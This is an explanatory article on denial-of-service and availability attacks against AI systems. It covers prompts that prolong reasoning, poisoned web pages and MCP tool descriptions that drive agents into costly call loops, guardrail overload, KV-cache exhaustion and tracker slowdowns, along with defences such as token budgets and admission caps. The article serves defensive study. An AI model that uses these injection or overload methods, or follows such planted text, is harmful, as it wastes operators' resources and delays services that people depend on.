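A language model writes one token at a time until it produces a stop token or the software reaches a length limit. Each token requires another run of the model, so an attacker who delays the stop token increases the computation required. In an early attack on translation models, changing a single character or token could push the output towards the limit. The researchers found that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation.

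Reasoning models are more exposed to this because they write out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) exploits this by adding a short string of odd-looking text to a question. An automated search looks for a string that makes the model begin with a phrase of doubt and remain uncertain, so that it keeps rechecking its work.

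The largest increase was 31.5-fold, for a small reasoning model answering school mathematics problems. The same problems gave very different results on other models.

| Model | Attacker's access | Normal tokens | Tokens under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7 billion parameters | Full access to the model | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Full access to the model | 253 | 1,980 | 7.8 |
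| QwQ-32b | Full access to the model | 991 | 3,298 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Black-box version of the attack | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | String found on another model | 363 | 798 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | String found on another model | 854 | 1,060 | 1.2 |

The headline figure partly reflects the length limit, which was 16,384 tokens for the small model. Its normal answers averaged 424 tokens, so no attack could have made them more than about 39 times longer. On harder problems, the same model normally wrote 1,271 tokens, so the limit allowed answers at most 13 times longer, and the attack made them 7.5 times longer. Accuracy on the school problems fell from 99.4% to 70.4%. Miao and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to answers that reached the limit before the model gave a result.

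Some other published ratios don't measure amplification. The ratio of 286.7 reported for an attack called ReasoningBomb, for example, compares the length of the model's output with the length of the attacker's prompt. Gu and colleagues put the increase over harmless questions at six to seven times.

Attackers don't need access to a model's weights to find such prompts. In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested two automated attackers that could only send text and read the reply. The better one made Microsoft's Phi-3 produce outputs averaging 2.7 times the length of the model's context window, the amount of text it is built to handle at once. In 46% of trials, the model was still writing when it reached the test's limit.

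The person who sends the request may not be the attacker. The OverThink attack hides irrelevant reasoning puzzles in public web content. A model that reads the page uses up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens and still gives the user a correct answer. An attacker can also poison the training data so that a trigger causes endless output, or flip bits in the weights that control when the model stops, which one team did with between one and four flips. A filter for hostile prompts would miss these last two attacks, but a hard limit on output length would stop the output.

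*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "overthinking", where the extra text stays on the task, from "unbounded drift", where the model loses the task or falls into a loop. Software can recognise a sentence repeated fifty times, but unnecessary reasoning is much harder to recognise because hard questions also take many steps.

### A queue with a few expensive requests

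Long requests also delay everyone else who uses the same server. Consider a server that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random, at an average of 6 a second, and each takes exactly 0.1 seconds to process. The average time a request waits for its turn is given by a standard formula:

wait = λ × E[S²] ÷ (2 × (1 − λ × E[S]))

Here λ is the number of arrivals per second, E[S] is the average processing time, and E[S²] is the average of the squared processing times. In this case the wait is 6 × 0.01 ÷ (2 × 0.4), or 0.075 seconds. Adding the 0.1 seconds of processing gives an average response time of 0.175 seconds.

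Now suppose the total stays at 6 requests a second, but 5% of them come from an attacker and take ten times as long. The average processing time rises to 0.145 seconds and the average squared time to 0.0595, so the wait becomes 6 × 0.0595 ÷ (2 × 0.13), or about 1.37 seconds. An honest user, whose own request still takes 0.1 seconds to process, gets a response after about 1.47 seconds.

| Share of expensive requests | Time the server is busy | Honest user's average response |
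|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.175 seconds |
| 2% | 71% | 0.41 seconds |
| 5% | 87% | 1.47 seconds |
| 7% | 98% | 10.9 seconds |
| 8% | more work than it can do | grows without limit |

The delay rises steeply because the server has less and less idle time to catch up. Long requests add extra delay through the squared term, since every request that arrives during one has to wait for it to finish. Above about 7.4%, work arrives faster than the server can complete it. At 8%, the queue would hold nearly two minutes of work after an hour and would still be growing.

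An attacker would need to send this server almost 4 ordinary requests a second to cause the same delay as 0.3 slow-to-process ones a second. A limit on requests per sender would be far more likely to catch the ordinary requests than the slow ones.

The example assumes that nobody gives up waiting and that processing times are fixed. It also assumes that requests are handled one at a time, whereas language models usually serve many together. The sharp rise near full capacity still appears in more realistic tests. Gu and colleagues describe GateDrain, an attack on systems where a small device answers easy questions and passes uncertain ones to a shared cloud model. By making more inputs look uncertain, the attack increased the load on the cloud by a factor of 2.16 without sending any extra requests. The cloud was already close to capacity, and the time within which 99% of honest requests were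 answered rose by a factor of between 2.26 and 12.8, depending on the pattern of arrivals.

Language model servers can also run out of memory before they run out of computing time. While writing an answer, the server stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache to avoid calculating them again. Each long conversation occupies part of this memory until it ends. If the memory fills up, the server has to make new requests wait or interrupt those already running. An attack called Fill and Squeeze targets this memory and the scheduler that divides it among users. In tests, the attack made legitimate users wait 20 to 280 times as long for the first word of an answer. Targeting the memory and scheduler did more damage in these tests than long outputs alone.

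### Chains of models and agents

In a system made of several models, one model's output often determines how much work the next must do. A camera system might run a face recogniser on every person its detector finds, so a picture that makes the detector report a hundred people who aren't there causes a hundred extra runs. AESOP, an attack that searches for the route through such a system that requires the most computation, increased the number of arithmetic operations by a factor of up to 2,407, compared with 117 for an attack on the most vulnerable single model.

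AESOP reports that even with realistic protections, including a limited queue and a minimum confidence for passing work on, the system couldn't cope. It could slow from 0.578 inputs a second to 0.006, or keep going by discarding 96.7% of its data.

Agents run a model in a loop, and each step feeds the growing record of earlier tool calls back into the model. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that changes only the text a tool supplies about itself through the Model Context Protocol. The altered text led agents to make long series of unnecessary calls that used more than 60,000 tokens and raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times. The agents still completed their tasks, so a test that checked only the final answer would have missed the attack.

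An injected message can also spread work among several agents. In another attack, one piece of text led agents to keep calling each other, which increased the number of calls up to 51-fold. Privilege separation may offer little help against this form of prompt injection because the agents need permission to call each other, so the agents also need a limit on calls per user request.

### Guardrails that refuse or run out of capacity

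A guardrail can deny service by blocking legitimate requests. Suppose the triage assistant has a filter that blocks requests for information about lethal drug doses. A paramedic's notes on an overdose might trigger it, leaving the patient without an urgency grade. This can happen by accident, but an attacker who learns which words trigger the filter can also put them in a document the assistant reads for every patient.

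An attack can make an AI system unavailable without necessarily slowing it. In one test, researchers played short phrases that sounded like safety warnings into a robot's audio channel, and in the most successful setting the robot halted 98.3% of the time. In another, a single altered image made robot-control models ignore later instructions in 76.2% of cases on average. Gu and colleagues don't class either as a latency attack, because the researchers didn't show that it increased computation, but both leave the owner without a working robot. The backdoor that 250 poisoned documents can plant also makes a model useless, by causing it to output gibberish.

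Attackers can instead use up the guardrail's capacity. Some guardrails are reasoning models that examine each request step by step, so text that prolongs reasoning works on them too. *From Shield to Target*, by Gu and colleagues, describes an attack that increased the tokens a guardrail used by 13 to 63 times and its response time by up to 148 times. One poisoned document was enough to delay other agents that shared the guardrail.

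When a guardrail is overloaded, its operator must either make requests wait or let them through unchecked. If requests wait, the denial of service succeeds, but letting them through unchecked would allow an attacker to follow the overload with a prompt injection. Operators can face this choice less often by giving the guardrail its own processors, strictly limiting its reasoning, and using a simpler check for routine requests.

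### Inflated bills

Cloud services add computing capacity when demand rises, so an attack may raise the bill while leaving response times almost unchanged. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million output tokens, 100,000 answers from the small model in the Chatter Attack test would cost about $424 at the normal length of 424 tokens each. If the attack lengthened them to 13,346 tokens each, they would cost about $13,346.

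Who pays for the extra tokens depends on how the attacker delivers the attack. An attacker who buys access under usage pricing pays for them, so this is a poor way to hurt the provider. The attack makes more sense with a free account, a fixed-price subscription or a stolen access key. An attacker can also put the attack text on a web page or in a tool description, and the company whose agent reads it then pays for every extra step.

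The resources an attacker needs are harder to establish. Gu and colleagues note that most papers report only the effects on the victim. One exception reports that it took about 165 seconds on a high-end processor to find a prompt that lengthens a small model's output. The attacker can then reuse that prompt repeatedly. A fair estimate would also include failed attempts.

A spending limit caps the account holder's bill, but the service stops once spending reaches the limit. An attacker who can run up costs can use this to cause an outage. Separate budgets for each customer or task would keep an attack on one from stopping service for the others, and an alert well below the limit would give staff time to find the cause.

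### Independent tests of attacks on detectors

Most of these figures come from the people who designed the attacks. EVADE, a study by Monteuuis and colleagues, independently tested four attacks that flood a detector with false boxes. It covered 15 detectors from the YOLO family, seven kinds of hardware and three image collections.

The results, as Gu and colleagues summarise them, are strong evidence against the practical importance of these four attacks. An attack designed for one version or size of YOLO did not work on another, so the attacker would have to know exactly which model the victim uses. Two of the attacks use one fixed pattern for all images, and these patterns failed even on a different set of driving scenes.

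Simple defences also worked well. An existing program that cleans altered images brought the number of detections back to about normal for all four attacks. JPEG compression often worked nearly as well, but one of the attacks remained partly effective on some models. Lowering the maximum number of detections from 300 to 10 cut the count to between 6 and 8, compared with about 5 for an unaltered image.

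EVADE also concluded that the attacks could not cause even a 100-millisecond delay if NMS ran on a graphics processor. On a general-purpose processor, an older model could take up to 2 seconds because it passes as many as 25,000 boxes to NMS. A newer model stayed under half a second because it passes at most 8,000.

Gu and colleagues worked out the delays from separate timings of NMS on artificial sets of boxes and did not time every attack on every machine. They tested the defences by counting the detections that came out of NMS, which reveals little about how long NMS took. They also tested the cleaning program and the compression against attackers who had not prepared for them. In tests with GateDrain, an adaptive attack defeated all twelve image-processing defences, including JPEG compression.

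EVADE still gives good reason to doubt that one printed pattern could slow down many different cars. Its results don't extend to trackers or language models, where at least some attacks transfer. For example, the odd strings in Chatter Attack lengthened the answers of commercial models they were not designed for, though by much less than on the original model.

### Rate limits and token budgets

A rate limit restricts how many requests a user may send in a given time. Miao and colleagues tested this and other defences on a simulated service that ran on one graphics processor. One request in ten was an attack, and the attacker had 20 accounts and five internet addresses.

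| Condition | Requests in progress | Time to first token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 22.4 ms | 78.8 |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 | 40.1 ms | 60.3 |
| Rate limit per user | 16.4 | 42.9 ms | 56.0 |
| Blocking an attacker who uses one address | 7.4 | 36.8 ms | 60.1 |
| Blocking an attacker who changes address | 19.3 | 43.8 ms | 52.9 |
| Second model that looks for excessive reasoning | 6.2 | 31.4 ms | 67.5 |
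| Limit of 8,192 output tokens | 6.2 | 30.0 ms | 71.3 |

The rate limit had almost no effect because the attacker sent requests no faster than honest users did. Blocking the attacker's addresses worked until the attacker switched to new ones. The 8,192-token limit helped most overall, even though it is generous.

The attack did limited harm in this test. Users would hardly notice an extra 18 milliseconds before the first word, and the service still produced 60 tokens a second, faster than most people read. The server's cache memory was only about 17% full. The harm might be much greater on a busier service, as the queue example suggests, but this experiment alone doesn't show that one hostile request in ten would bring down a large provider. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

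The second model missed up to 65.6% of attacks, and it could judge an answer only after the server had finished writing it. The service suspended an account for ten minutes after three suspicious outputs. This rule could lock out an honest user whose assistant reads a document containing hostile text.

A token limit works without anyone judging whether a request is hostile, which is useful because detectors can be easy to fool. ReasoningBomb reports that its attack got past the detectors it was tested against more than 98% of the time. Software has to enforce the limit, because an instruction in the prompt to "be brief" may shorten ordinary answers, but the model can ignore it and an attacker may be able to override it.

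A limit harms honest users with unusually hard questions, because their answers get cut off. The triage assistant shows only an urgency grade and two lines of text, so a tight limit on that part would do no harm. If the model reasons before it answers, the supplier would have to find out how much reasoning the most complicated real patients require and allow for that.

In the queue example, when 5% of requests are hostile, stopping every request after 0.3 seconds would reduce the honest user's average response time from 1.47 to 0.22 seconds. With this limit, the queue would stay finite until about a third of all requests were hostile.

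### Limits before and after the expensive step

A limit reduces the work of a step only if it takes effect before that work happens. EVADE's limit of 10 detections applies after NMS has finished. If 19,000 boxes enter NMS, the software still compares them, produces its list and then deletes all but 10, so the limit reduces the tracker's work but not the work of NMS. To protect NMS, the software has to discard the least confident boxes before the comparisons begin.

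Gu and colleagues call a limit on what enters a step an admission cap and a limit on what leaves it an emission cap. For a language model that is writing an answer, the two coincide, because each output token requires one run of the model and stopping the output stops the work. (Reading a very long prompt takes work too, and a limit on output does nothing about that.)

TrackShield, a defence against the SlowTrack attack, limits how many tracked objects and new boxes enter each round of matching inside the tracker. These limits alone cut the tracking time under attack from 139.90 to 12.62 milliseconds. Also deleting probable false objects reduced it to 6.27 milliseconds, compared with a normal time of 3.27. Limiting the detector's output had not been enough, because false objects from earlier frames kept accumulating in the tracker.

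The defence did not restore tracking accuracy, and its designers did not test it against an attacker who had adapted to it. They also tried a tracker that compares the appearance of each detected object before matching. The caps had no effect on that comparison, which took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking.

An attacker can also overload the system while staying just under the limit at every step. A ten-step agent with a limit of 8,000 tokens per step can use 80,000 tokens on one request. Operators therefore need a total budget for each request as well as limits on each step, and the budget has to cover every model, tool and guardrail the request reaches.

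Per-user budgets fail if an attacker can open many accounts. GateDrain tested a defence that adds a single shared limit for all unverified users. During an attack from many false accounts, the 99th-percentile response time for honest requests fell from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the system also rejected 52.1% of legitimate cloud requests from unverified users, up from 2.8%. The small model on the device had to answer those requests instead, with some loss of accuracy.

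## When a security fault becomes a failure in a critical situation

A late or wrong answer does harm only if somebody relies on it. A situation is critical when a failure would do severe harm, there is little time to notice and correct it, and nothing else can do the system's job. Any of these conditions can change within an hour while the software stays the same.

Suppose an attack stops the triage assistant from answering for half an hour. At four in the morning, with two patients in the waiting room, the nurse grades both on paper and neither is worse off. After a motorway crash, the same half hour could leave someone with internal bleeding waiting behind people with broken fingers. Gu and colleagues similarly argue that a fivefold slowdown is harmless if the system still meets its deadline, while a 1.5-fold slowdown can be catastrophic if it makes the system miss it.

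### How much slowdown it takes to miss a deadline

As explained earlier, when an attack slows one stage by a factor A, the total time grows by a factor of 1 + f × (A − 1), where f is the share of the time that the stage normally takes. Gu and colleagues derive a deadline condition from this. With a normal total time T and a deadline D, the system is late when T × (1 + f × (A − 1)) exceeds D. Solving for A gives

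A > 1 + (D/T − 1) ÷ f

For example, a camera system that normally takes 50 milliseconds and has a deadline of 100 milliseconds has 50 to spare. A stage that takes 5% of the normal time, or 2.5 milliseconds, would have to take 21 times as long (52.5 milliseconds) to use up the spare time. A stage that takes half of the normal time, or 25 milliseconds, would only have to take three times as long (75 milliseconds).

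| Deadline | Spare time | Slowdown needed if the stage takes 5% of the time | Slowdown needed if it takes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ms | 10 ms | more than 5 times | more than 1.4 times |
| 100 ms | 50 ms | more than 21 times | more than 3 times |
| 200 ms | 150 ms | more than 61 times | more than 7 times |

A tenfold slowdown of one stage would be enough in four of these six cases. Most papers on such attacks report the slowdown, but few report the stage's share, the normal time and the deadline, so a reader usually can't tell which case applies.

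Groundswell, the attack that floods a detector with false boxes, is an exception because its designers adopted a deadline of 30 milliseconds. The most aggressive version made the system miss the deadline by 11.4 milliseconds, but the system still met it under the stealthier version, so in this test the attacker had to choose between staying inconspicuous and making the system late. Gu and colleagues add that no single deadline suits all self-driving cars, since the acceptable delay depends on factors such as speed and braking distance.

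The formula also treats the normal time as fixed, but a camera system has more to process on a crowded street than on an empty one. An engineer should therefore use the slowest normal time, when the system has the least time to spare.

### Six conditions for a system failure

Gu and colleagues list six conditions that decide whether a slow component makes the whole system fail. The formula accounts for the attacked stage's share of the total time and helps assess headroom, which compares the largest slowdown an attack can cause with the slowdown needed to miss the deadline. The TrackFlood tests show why headroom matters. The smaller image changes caused no missed deadlines at 33 milliseconds, while the larger ones, tested with a different tracker, made the system miss every deadline.

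Clipping happens when a time limit or a cap on output cuts the attack short, so the attack causes missing or incomplete results instead of a longer delay. If the triage assistant times out after 20 seconds, its response times will look normal during an attack even though the nurse sees a screen of blank grades. Testers therefore need to count missing grades as well as measure response times.

Accumulation means that an attack's effects build up over time. If a car's camera delivers 30 frames a second, losing one frame matters little, but losing 30 in a row leaves the car without a new picture for a second. Averages don't show whether the lost frames were consecutive. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the number of consecutive missed deadlines and the time the system needs to recover after the attack stops.

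When users share a system, the delay from a hostile input spreads to people who never received one, as in the earlier queue example. The right measurement is therefore the response time of honest users.

The last condition, which Gu and colleagues call consequence mapping, is how the wider system responds to a late result. A car might continue on its last known picture of the road, hand control to a driver or pull over. Depending on which it does, the same delay could end in a collision, a startled driver or a late arrival.

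### SlowTrack's simulated crashes

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested the whole chain from an altered image to a crash. Trackers keep a list of objects, including those that have vanished for a few frames, in case a passing lorry has hidden them. SlowTrack keeps this list growing by making false objects appear in different regions of the picture in turn and bringing each group back before the tracker drops it.

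The average slowdowns given earlier, 453.8-fold for tracking and 28.4-fold for the whole pipeline, cover four camera pipelines, two video collections and three graphics cards. In the pipeline that Ma and colleagues consider the most practical, the attack raised total time on one card from about 21 milliseconds to 1,082. Tracking normally took a little under a quarter of the 21 milliseconds. By the deadline formula, slowing the tracker about 18-fold would have missed a 100-millisecond deadline, and the attack slowed it more than 220-fold. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 15 metres in 1,082 milliseconds.

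To test how such delays affect a car, the researchers added them to Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. They used two scenes, one in which another car changed lanes and one at a junction with stop signs, and ran each scene ten times for each pipeline and attack. Without an attack, the car never crashed. The table compares SlowTrack with Overload, the stronger of two earlier attacks that target only the detector. The delays come from processing recorded video on one graphics card, and the crash rates combine both scenes.

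| Pipeline | Delay under Overload | Crashes under Overload | Delay under SlowTrack | Crashes under SlowTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 411 ms | 35% | 1,082 ms | 95% |
| FairMOT | 914 ms | 40% | 1,731 ms | 100% |
| ByteTrack | 427 ms | 40% | 621 ms | 85% |
| BoT-SORT | 3,195 ms | 50% | 4,101 ms | 100% |

SlowTrack's average crash rate was 95%. The two earlier attacks averaged about 30% between them, with 41% for Overload and 20% for the other.

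Longer delays did not always come with higher crash rates. Overload delayed BoT-SORT by more than three seconds and caused crashes in half of the runs, while SlowTrack delayed ByteTrack by 621 milliseconds and caused crashes in 85%. According to the paper, the simulated delays were based on measurements of SORT, so it is unclear what delay the car experienced in the runs for the other pipelines. The introduction also gives a crash rate of 70%, which doesn't match the results table.

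The experiment is still good evidence that a delay can cause a crash when the driving software has no adequate response to late information, but it is much weaker evidence about cars on real roads. The attacker needed full knowledge of the detector, and Ma and colleagues say it is unclear whether SlowTrack works in the physical world. Gu and colleagues point out that if a car were programmed to stop safely when its camera system falls behind, a comparable delay would cause a loss of service instead of a collision.

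A later attack came closer to physical conditions by projecting patterns into the scene. *SlowPerception* (2024) reports an average delay of 2.5 seconds on videos filmed from the viewpoint of a moving car, with the tracker causing 99% of the delay. The 97% collision rate that Gu and colleagues quote for this attack again comes from a simulator.

### When a later check catches a wrong answer

A wrong answer, like a late one, does not always cause harm. Trackers typically ignore an object until the detector has reported it in several consecutive frames, and they remember a real object when the detector briefly misses it. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attack on the detector might have to succeed more than 98% of the time to change the tracker's output. The tracker's memory protects a car from wrong detections, but SlowTrack fills that memory with false objects, so a safeguard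 for integrity can create a weakness in availability.

Two checks are much better than one only if their errors are independent. If two readers each miss 10% of tumours independently, both miss the same tumour 1% of the time. An attacker can remove that advantage by altering the image they both examine. A reader who sees the other's answer first may also repeat the mistake.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three ways to use AI in breast screening. AI can replace one of the two radiologists who read each scan, sort the scans by how likely cancer is, or advise a radiologist before they decide. Suppose an attack makes the AI call a visible tumour normal. If the AI has replaced one radiologist, the other still has a fair chance of finding the tumour, provided they haven't seen the AI's answer. If the AI sorts the scans, it puts this one in a group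 where the radiologist expects little cancer. If the AI is an adviser, the radiologist sees its wrong answer just before deciding.

### Over-reliance and time pressure

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of its size. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

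| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. No real AI was involved, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 12 times in 40, so the figures don't predict how often such mistakes would happen in a working hospital. But the order of events resembles that of a backdoored system, which also behaves correctly until its users trust it.

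Experience gave more protection in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. The share stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers, but this could partly be luck, because each group provided only 30 readings with the AI's help.

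Warnings may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

The evidence that time pressure makes people more likely to accept wrong advice comes from pathology and is less consistent. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), 28 medical experts made judgements before receiving AI advice. They abandoned 38 correct judgements after wrong advice and corrected 29 wrong ones after good advice. Time pressure had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, although a score for how closely the experts followed wrong advice rose from 0.58 to 0.65. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) found a significant increase in reliance on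 AI advice under time pressure.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), however, reports that pathologists were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the advice was right. Time pressure still seemed to worsen the effects of automation bias. These results suggest that the triage nurse should form a view of each patient before looking at the assistant's grade. That would protect patients from a corrupted grade, but the nurse would also ignore some good advice, and would probably skip the step on a busy night.

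None of these experiments involved an attacker. An attacker who could choose which patients the assistant gets wrong would pick the cases a hurried nurse is least likely to question, so the share of errors staff catch in ordinary use probably overstates the share they would catch during an attack.

### Stopping or continuing under suspicion

A system may show signs of an attack without giving its owner any proof. Let p be the probability that the next action is corrupted, C the harm a corrupted action would do, and S the harm of stopping. If stopping prevents all of C, the owner should stop when

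p × C > S

With C = 100 and S = 5, the owner should stop when p exceeds 5%. The units don't matter as long as both harms use the same ones. A better fallback lowers the harm of stopping. If nurses practise with the paper protocol so often that S falls to 1, the threshold falls to 1%. After the motorway crash, S might be 40, and it would make sense to continue if p is below 40%.

The owner can't determine p from an alarm alone. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 inputs are hostile and would corrupt an action, and that a detector flags 90 of them. If it also flags 5% of the harmless inputs, it raises 4,995 false alarms, and the probability that an alarm is real is 90 ÷ 5,085, or 1.8%, so the owner should continue. If it flags only 1% of the harmless inputs, it raises 999 false alarms, and the probability is 8.3%, so the owner should stop.

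Many systems have an option between stopping and continuing, such as asking a person to confirm each action. Suppose the delay adds 1 to the expected harm and the person catches 90% of the corrupted actions. The expected harm is then 1 + 10p, compared with 100p for continuing unchecked and 5 for stopping, so confirmation is best when p is between about 1% and 40%. However, if automation bias leads the person to catch only half of the corrupted actions, the expected harm is 1 + 50p, and stopping becomes better above 8%.

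Two events in November 2026 involved this kind of choice, though investigators found no attack behind either. On 13 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that the transport secretary called the halt a precaution, taken because controllers were receiving unreliable information. About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air and couldn't just stop. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) reports that all of them landed safely and that some radio frequencies and radar channels stayed available. Airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, not all of them because of the halt.

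The other case involved Workday, which provides personnel software. During a test of its disaster recovery site, systems there unexpectedly connected to live databases. Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* reports that Workday shut its customers out while it checked the data. It gave up availability to protect integrity. That was probably sensible for personnel records, since most people can wait a day to book a holiday but a corrupted payroll is hard to repair.

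### Attackers who want the system to stop

If a system stops whenever it detects an attack, an attacker can stop it by deliberately triggering detection, which is often easier than deceiving the system. Gu and colleagues give the example of programs that check whether a model's answer is provably stable and withhold it if not. An attacker can make such a program deny service by repeatedly sending inputs that fail the check. With the harm values used above, 20 unnecessary stops do as much damage as one corrupted action.

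The owner could respond by requiring stronger evidence before stopping, but an attacker can exploit this too. In the example with 999 false alarms, suppose the attacker adds 1,000 messages that look hostile but are harmless. The probability that an alarm is real drops from 8.3% to 90 ÷ 2,089, or 4.3%. An owner who follows the 5% rule will now let flagged inputs through, including the 90 dangerous ones.

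The best remedy is to shut down only the suspect part of a system, which causes less disruption. The FAA stabilised its network by blocking two sites that were sending inconsistent data, and a hospital could likewise cut off one suspicious source of guidelines while the triage assistant continues with the rest. The hospital could also disable the assistant's booking tool and keep its grading function. An attacker who triggers such a response gains little, so the owner can act on weaker evidence.

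The fallback itself must be safe. If a hospital's emergency procedure is to switch off the guardrail or use an older model with weaker defences, an attacker may cause an outage to reach the easier target.

### Fallbacks that can't cope

A fallback also needs enough capacity. Suppose a nurse can grade 20 patients an hour on paper. If 12 arrive in an hour, the department can manage without the assistant. If 30 arrive each hour, the queue grows by ten patients an hour, and after two hours a new arrival waits an hour for a grade. Testing the paper protocol on a quiet afternoon would not reveal this shortfall, and an attacker can wait for a busy night.

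Hospitals had to rely on such fallbacks in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. WSGW's *What to know as Microsoft clients hit by massive global outages* reports that Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston cancelled all non-urgent surgery and appointments, and a nurse there described going back to paper charts. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York postponed every procedure that required anaesthesia. The hospitals stayed open by cutting services, which delayed treatment for patients whose care was important but not urgent.

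Automatic fallbacks can spread a failure. Cloud companies divert traffic from failed servers to working ones. If 14% of identical servers are out, each of the others has to handle about 16% more traffic, and if half are out, twice as much. During Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026, one group of gateway servers was already missing about 14% of its capacity when a routine diversion of Teams traffic raised the load. This exposed a software defect that had gone unnoticed since July. As servers failed, their traffic moved to others, and more than 80% eventually stopped responding. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* describes a similar spread in October 2025, when failures in one part of Microsoft's network unbalanced the rest and reached regions that the original fault hadn't affected.

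### Dependence on a few providers

Many organisations rent the same few AI models and run them in the same few clouds. The company Ookla operates Downdetector, a website where people report services that aren't working. Ookla counts a major disruption day when a service receives more than ten times its usual number of reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that the company counted 51 such days at four leading AI services in the first three months of 2026, up from six in the same period a year earlier.

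Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 disruption days, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* notes that Claude had received almost no reports in early 2025. A service that usually gets five reports reaches the threshold at 51, while one that usually gets 2,000 needs more than 20,000. Claude's total may therefore partly reflect a growing number of users. The other three services had 12 disruption days between them, still twice the 2025 figure for all four. The count measures complaints, so it doesn't show how long any service was down, and it is not evidence of attacks.

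A second supplier gives less protection if both suppliers depend on the same component. Suppose a hospital can use either of two AI services, and each is down 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If half of each service's downtime comes from a shared cloud provider, both are down at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. Shared components also affect integrity. Two triage products built on the same language model could contain the same backdoor, in which case their agreement about a patient would be weak evidence that they are right.

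In early September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had problems at once, according to OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an automatically generated entry in an incident database. Politis' *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Hit by Widespread Disruptions* reports that shared internet infrastructure was suspected, but that nobody had confirmed a common cause. Users leaving one failing service might also have overloaded the next. In either case, a company that planned to switch from one of these chatbots to another would have found both unreliable.

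### The outages of November 2026 and emergency patching

The November outages show the harm that losing a widely shared service can cause, though they weren't failures of AI models. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft's outage affected 74 countries and territories and that Canadian hospitals lost email. A British trade union said the outage had a "serious impact" on health care, while UA.News reports that the British government said critical services had continued to operate. Three weeks earlier, a power problem at one Google data centre in London disrupted card payments across Europe for customers of the bank Revolut.

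Unintended faults can work much like a denial-of-service attack. The FAA's old telecommunications equipment became unstable when it received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. A contractor had been installing a new router at one of the two sites involved. On 16 November a software bug slowed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and customers of other banks noticed the slowdown when they dealt with Chase.

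Some experts blamed recent tech outages on emergency patching. The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026) reports that AI tools have made it faster and cheaper to find software flaws, and that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Companies may install urgent fixes within hours, before fully testing them. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that bank executives described rushing to deal with patches after an outage that week.

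The link to patching is clearest in an October episode. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that CISA urged organisations to install fixes or take their systems offline after AI systems helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Many sites did go offline, according to the Cato Institute, which also attributes the November outages at banks and the National Security Agency to security patches in an article arguing against strict regulation of AI. JPMorgan Chase, however, attributed its outage to a software bug in a hardware system. Emergency patching explains the two largest failures even less well, since Microsoft traced its outage to a defect from July and the FAA's investigation pointed to communications equipment. Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026) reports that the US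 director of national intelligence told Congress there was so far no sign of a connection between the outages.

Organisations still have to decide how quickly to patch. Of the 100,000 software vulnerabilities that researchers and companies disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. An organisation that installs every fix immediately risks many faulty updates to close flaws that nobody may ever attack. Waiting for proof of an attack can be just as harmful, since attackers were exploiting the Langflow flaw within a day of its disclosure. A hospital can reduce both risks by installing an urgent fix first on a spare copy of the triage assistant, keeping the previous version ready, and scheduling the change for a time when the nurse could work on paper.

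## What security contributes to a judgement of trustworthiness

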